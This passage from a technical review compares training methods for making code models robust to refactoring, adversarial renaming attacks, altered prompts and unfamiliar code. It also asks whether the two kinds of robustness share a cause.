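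The table averages the results for the three small models over the three tasks that every method could handle.

| Training method | Accuracy, original code | Accuracy, refactored code | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCode | 98.8% | 93.7% | 29.0% |
| MixCode | 95.8% | 92.6% | 33.9% |
| Random deletion | 93.5% | 85.9% | 36.8% |
| Random swap | 96.2% | 90.5% | 36.9% |
| No augmentation | 95.6% | 90.4% | 38.2% |
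| Synonym replacement | 91.8% | 81.4% | 41.9% |
| Random insertion | 88.2% | 78.0% | 42.1% |
| Back-translation | 91.0% | 83.8% | 45.7% |

The two robustness tests rank the methods similarly. GenCode and MixCode come first and second on both, and the rank correlation over all eight methods is 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But ranking the methods by accuracy on the original code gives an equally high correlation with the attack ranking (0.86) and a higher one with the refactored-code ranking (0.95). The agreement may therefore only show that some training methods produce better models than others. Several text-based methods were especially harmful for identifying authors, a task that depends on programmers' style. Random insertion cut CodeBERT's accuracy on this task from 91% to 60%, even on unaltered code.

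GenCode raised accuracy on refactored code by 3.3 points and on original code by 3.2. The gap between the two accuracies stayed at about five points, so the models got better at their tasks without becoming less sensitive to refactoring. MixCode narrowed the gap to 3.2 points. Higher accuracy doesn't directly explain GenCode's lower attack success rate, because that rate counts only programs the model classified correctly before the attack.

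The same training can also improve a model's results on one test and worsen them on another. In clone detection, random insertion raised CodeT5's accuracy on refactored code from 91.9% to 93.3%, but it also raised the ALERT attack's success rate from 23.0% to 29.8%.

Training on refactored programs alone didn't help against the attacks, which succeeded 38.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% without augmentation. This fits a finding that Dong and colleagues attribute to Bielik and Vechev, that simply adding altered code does little for robustness. Dong and colleagues, however, present GenCode's success as contradicting that finding. Training on programs chosen at random from GenCode's full pool lowered the rate to 32.3%, so more than half of GenCode's improvement came from the variety of altered programs and the rest from picking the hardest ones. The exact split is uncertain because the paper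 gives two values for some of GenCode's results, such as 48.87% and 39.87% for the success rate of ALERT's attacks on GraphCodeBERT when the task is identifying authors.

Gains were smaller for two newer language models with 7 billion parameters. On refactored code, GenCode raised accuracy by an average of 0.98 points for StarCoder2 and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The gain for the three small models was 2.9 points. Dong and colleagues didn't attack the newer models because they considered existing attacks poorly suited to them, so their gains can't be compared with the 8.42 points. The newer models still had room to improve, since StarCoder2 without augmentation scored 98.4% on original code and 93.1% on refactored code.

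### Resisting attacks without losing accuracy

Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, changed both pre-training and fine-tuning to try to avoid the loss of accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. They pre-train with contrastive learning, in which a model learns to represent versions of the same program similarly and different programs differently. The versions are the original program, a random rewrite, and a rewrite chosen using gradients so that its representation is as far as possible from the original's.

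Fine-tuning then uses "staggered" adversarial training. The model trains normally for an epoch, then is attacked and trained on the resulting adversarial examples. Standard adversarial training attacks the model on every batch. The table gives F1 scores for summarising Python functions.

| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Unaltered code | Attacked code |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training, ordinary fine-tuning | 33.3 | 26.2 |
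| No pre-training, adversarial fine-tuning | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Contrastive, ordinary fine-tuning | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Contrastive, adversarial fine-tuning | 33.0 | 32.7 |
| Contrastive, staggered fine-tuning | 42.1 | 40.7 |

After contrastive pre-training, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than adversarial fine-tuning on unaltered code but lower on attacked code. Staggered fine-tuning scored higher than either method on unaltered and attacked code alike, so a model can gain robustness to these attacks without losing accuracy. Its advantage was smaller on other tasks. In summarising Java, it scored 41.8 on unaltered code, compared with 41.2 for ordinary fine-tuning, and in clone detection all the contrastive models scored within about half a point of each other.

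Jia and colleagues say ordinary fine-tuning gives better "generalization", by which they mean a higher score on unattacked test code. Their results therefore concern the balance between clean and adversarial error, and provide no evidence about natural shift.

### Training with unfamiliar code

Bui (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, approached the problem from the other direction, by adding unfamiliar programs to the training data. The method gives each program a number called its energy. If fᵢ(x) is the model's raw score for class i and T is a constant, the energy is

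E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

A program that scores highly for some class has low energy. Training combines the usual loss with a penalty on the energies of familiar programs x_in and unfamiliar programs x_out:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The penalty applies when a familiar program's energy is above the limit m_in or an unfamiliar program's energy is below the limit m_out. The unfamiliar programs don't need labels, so they are easy to collect.

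The method made unfamiliar code much easier to detect. For one network that classified C programs, AUROC was 14.7% with low confidence as the warning sign, 74.1% with the energy of an ordinarily trained network, and 99.95% after training with the penalty. But the unfamiliar programs in the training and test sets came from the same random sample of CodeNet so, as with COOD+, the near-perfect score doesn't measure how well the detector would recognise a different kind of unfamiliar code.

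Detecting unfamiliar code is also different from handling it correctly. Bui used the energy to discard 64% of the test functions in a method-naming task whose test set came from separate projects. F1 on the remaining functions was 74.4%, compared with 44.3% after discarding the same share at random. F1 was higher because the energy removed functions the model would probably have named wrongly.

The same training made predictions more stable under five kinds of rewriting. On average over five models, the share of predicted method names that changed fell from 23.2% to 17.2%. The paper's text reports an improvement of 6.7%, but the improvements in its table average 5.9 points. Bui calls these rewrites adversarial attacks, though they involve no search. The measure counts changed predictions instead of errors. F1 scores were below 50%, so many of the changes may have replaced one wrong name with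 another.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing transfer, because training on unfamiliar programs made models more stable on rewritten ones. But Bui compared these models only with models trained without the extra programs. Training a model on those programs without the energy penalty would show whether the penalty contributed to the stability or the additional code alone explains it.

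### Altered prompts for code generators

A code-generating model sometimes has to change its output when its input changes. If the variable `i` in a prompt is renamed `b`, the model should continue with `b`, but it should ignore a typo. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the two cases differently in training. It leaves typos and inserted dead code out of the loss, so the model reads them without learning to write them. It also penalises the model if predictions for the unaltered parts of a program differ between the original and altered versions.

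They trained CodeGen models on code altered with *ReCode*'s changes and tested them on *ReCode*, measuring the robust pass rate with ten altered versions of each prompt. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 6 billion parameters.

| Training | Original prompts | Docstring | Function name | Syntax | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.3% | 12.8% | 14.4% | 2.2% | 25.5% |
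| More ordinary code | 47.3% | 20.2% | 22.2% | 2.6% | 35.8% |
| Data augmentation | 45.3% | 20.5% | 21.9% | 27.7% | 42.2% |
| CodeFort | 45.5% | 23.1% | 22.5% | 27.7% | 44.9% |

Training on more ordinary, unaltered code made the model more robust to docstring, function-name and format changes. It hardly helped with syntax changes, where the model improved only after training on altered code. Plain augmentation achieved almost all of that improvement. Across three model sizes, CodeFort averaged 21.74%, compared with 14.79% for training on ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues expect their models to do well on other realistic benchmarks because the training programs were real, but they don't test this.

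Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, also found that ordinary training provided most of the benefit. They fine-tuned six versions of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 30,000 programming instructions, either unaltered or with changes to the English text. The table shows average success rates on HumanEval.

| Fine-tuning | Unaltered prompts | Altered prompts | Relative drop |
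|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Unaltered instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Altered instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Fine-tuning on altered instructions raised the average score on altered prompts by 20.6 points, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 20.1 of them. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it also lowered the average score on unaltered prompts by one point. The relative drop in score from unaltered to altered prompts makes the benefit look larger, partly because this measure shrinks when the score on unaltered prompts falls. The effect also varied between models. On altered prompts, using altered instructions raised one version of CodeLlama from 25.4% to 29.3% but lowered DeepSeek-Coder from 45.2% to 42.4%.

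Liu and colleagues also trained StarCoderBase, a model with 1 billion parameters, on one level of change and tested it on the others. These are its success rates:

| Test prompts | Unaltered training | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 21.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Character changes | 14.3% | 15.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
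| Word changes | 18.4% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Sentence changes | 18.9% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% |

Training on character changes helped slightly with altered characters, but the model did worse on altered words and sentences than after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on word changes didn't help even with altered words. The relative drop on them shrank from 13.6% to 3.5%, but only because the success rate fell further on unaltered prompts than on altered ones. Many of these differences amount to only two or three of the 161 problems, so the safest conclusion is that training on one kind of change gave no dependable protection against another. Such weak transfer between typos and synonyms gives little reason to assume that training on typos would help with unfamiliar libraries.

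### The missing comparison across models

A limited search found no study that measures both resistance to attack and accuracy under natural shift across many code models. The closest is *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), which compares two vulnerability detectors under three attacks. VulLLM had the better F1 under every attack and didn't become less robust on out-of-distribution samples. Comparing two detectors can't establish that the two kinds of robustness are correlated, since one detector may be better overall.

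Results for general language models are mixed. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a roughly neutral correlation between the two kinds of robustness for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a negative one for the 13-billion version and a positive one for Mixtral 8x7B. It calculates each correlation within a single model, so the results don't show whether the models that resist attacks best also handle shift best.

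Researchers in image classification have a useful way to separate robustness from general ability. They plot each model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on ordinary ones and fit a line. A model above the line does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts. The same could be done for attacks on code models, and the distances from the two lines then compared. Here are four invented models:

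| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on new projects | Distance from line | Accuracy under attack | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 52% | +2 | 28% | −2 |
| B | 70% | 58% | −2 | 42% | +2 |
| C | 80% | 68% | −2 | 52% | +2 |
| D | 90% | 82% | +2 | 58% | −2 |

Accuracy on new projects and accuracy under attack have a correlation of 0.94 because both rise with ordinary accuracy. Their distances from the lines that predict each one from ordinary accuracy have a correlation of −1, so a model that handles new projects better than predicted handles attacks worse than predicted. A similar pattern could be hidden in GenCode's results, since ordinary accuracy predicted both rankings.

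A real study would need dozens of models on one task, with projects randomly split between training and testing. Every attack should have the same query budget. Accuracy under attack should be measured on all inputs, unlike an attack success rate, which usually counts only the inputs the model got right before the attack.

### Do both failures have the same cause?

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the same weakness causes both kinds of failure. The CodeFort results suggest several separate weaknesses, because training on more ordinary code reduced failures on altered docstrings but barely changed those on altered syntax. *CTBENCH* (2024) found a similar pattern in image models when it tested certified training, which aims to guarantee that no sufficiently small change to an image alters the model's answer. On corrupted pictures of handwritten digits, certified training greatly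 improved robustness to some corruptions and greatly reduced it for others. A single score for natural shift could hide similar differences between unfamiliar names, libraries and languages.

Reasoning also seems to help with some failures more than others. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the performance losses in CodeCrash. But o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did better than GPT-4o in Python and no better on the hardest problems in Gleam. Reasoning can help a model work through confusing code in a language it knows, but it can't easily make up for not knowing a new language's syntax.

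Variable names are a plausible shared cause of errors on renamed code and on unfamiliar repositories. To test this, researchers could train one model with variable and function names randomly hidden and another on the same code with names visible, then give both the same renaming attacks and the same unfamiliar repositories. CodeFort includes this kind of hiding in its training, but it added only about 0.2 points to the smallest model's robust pass rate, so the test might need a stronger version. If hiding names reduced both kinds of error, and the improvement on new repositories came mainly from files with unusual names, that would be good evidence of a common cause.
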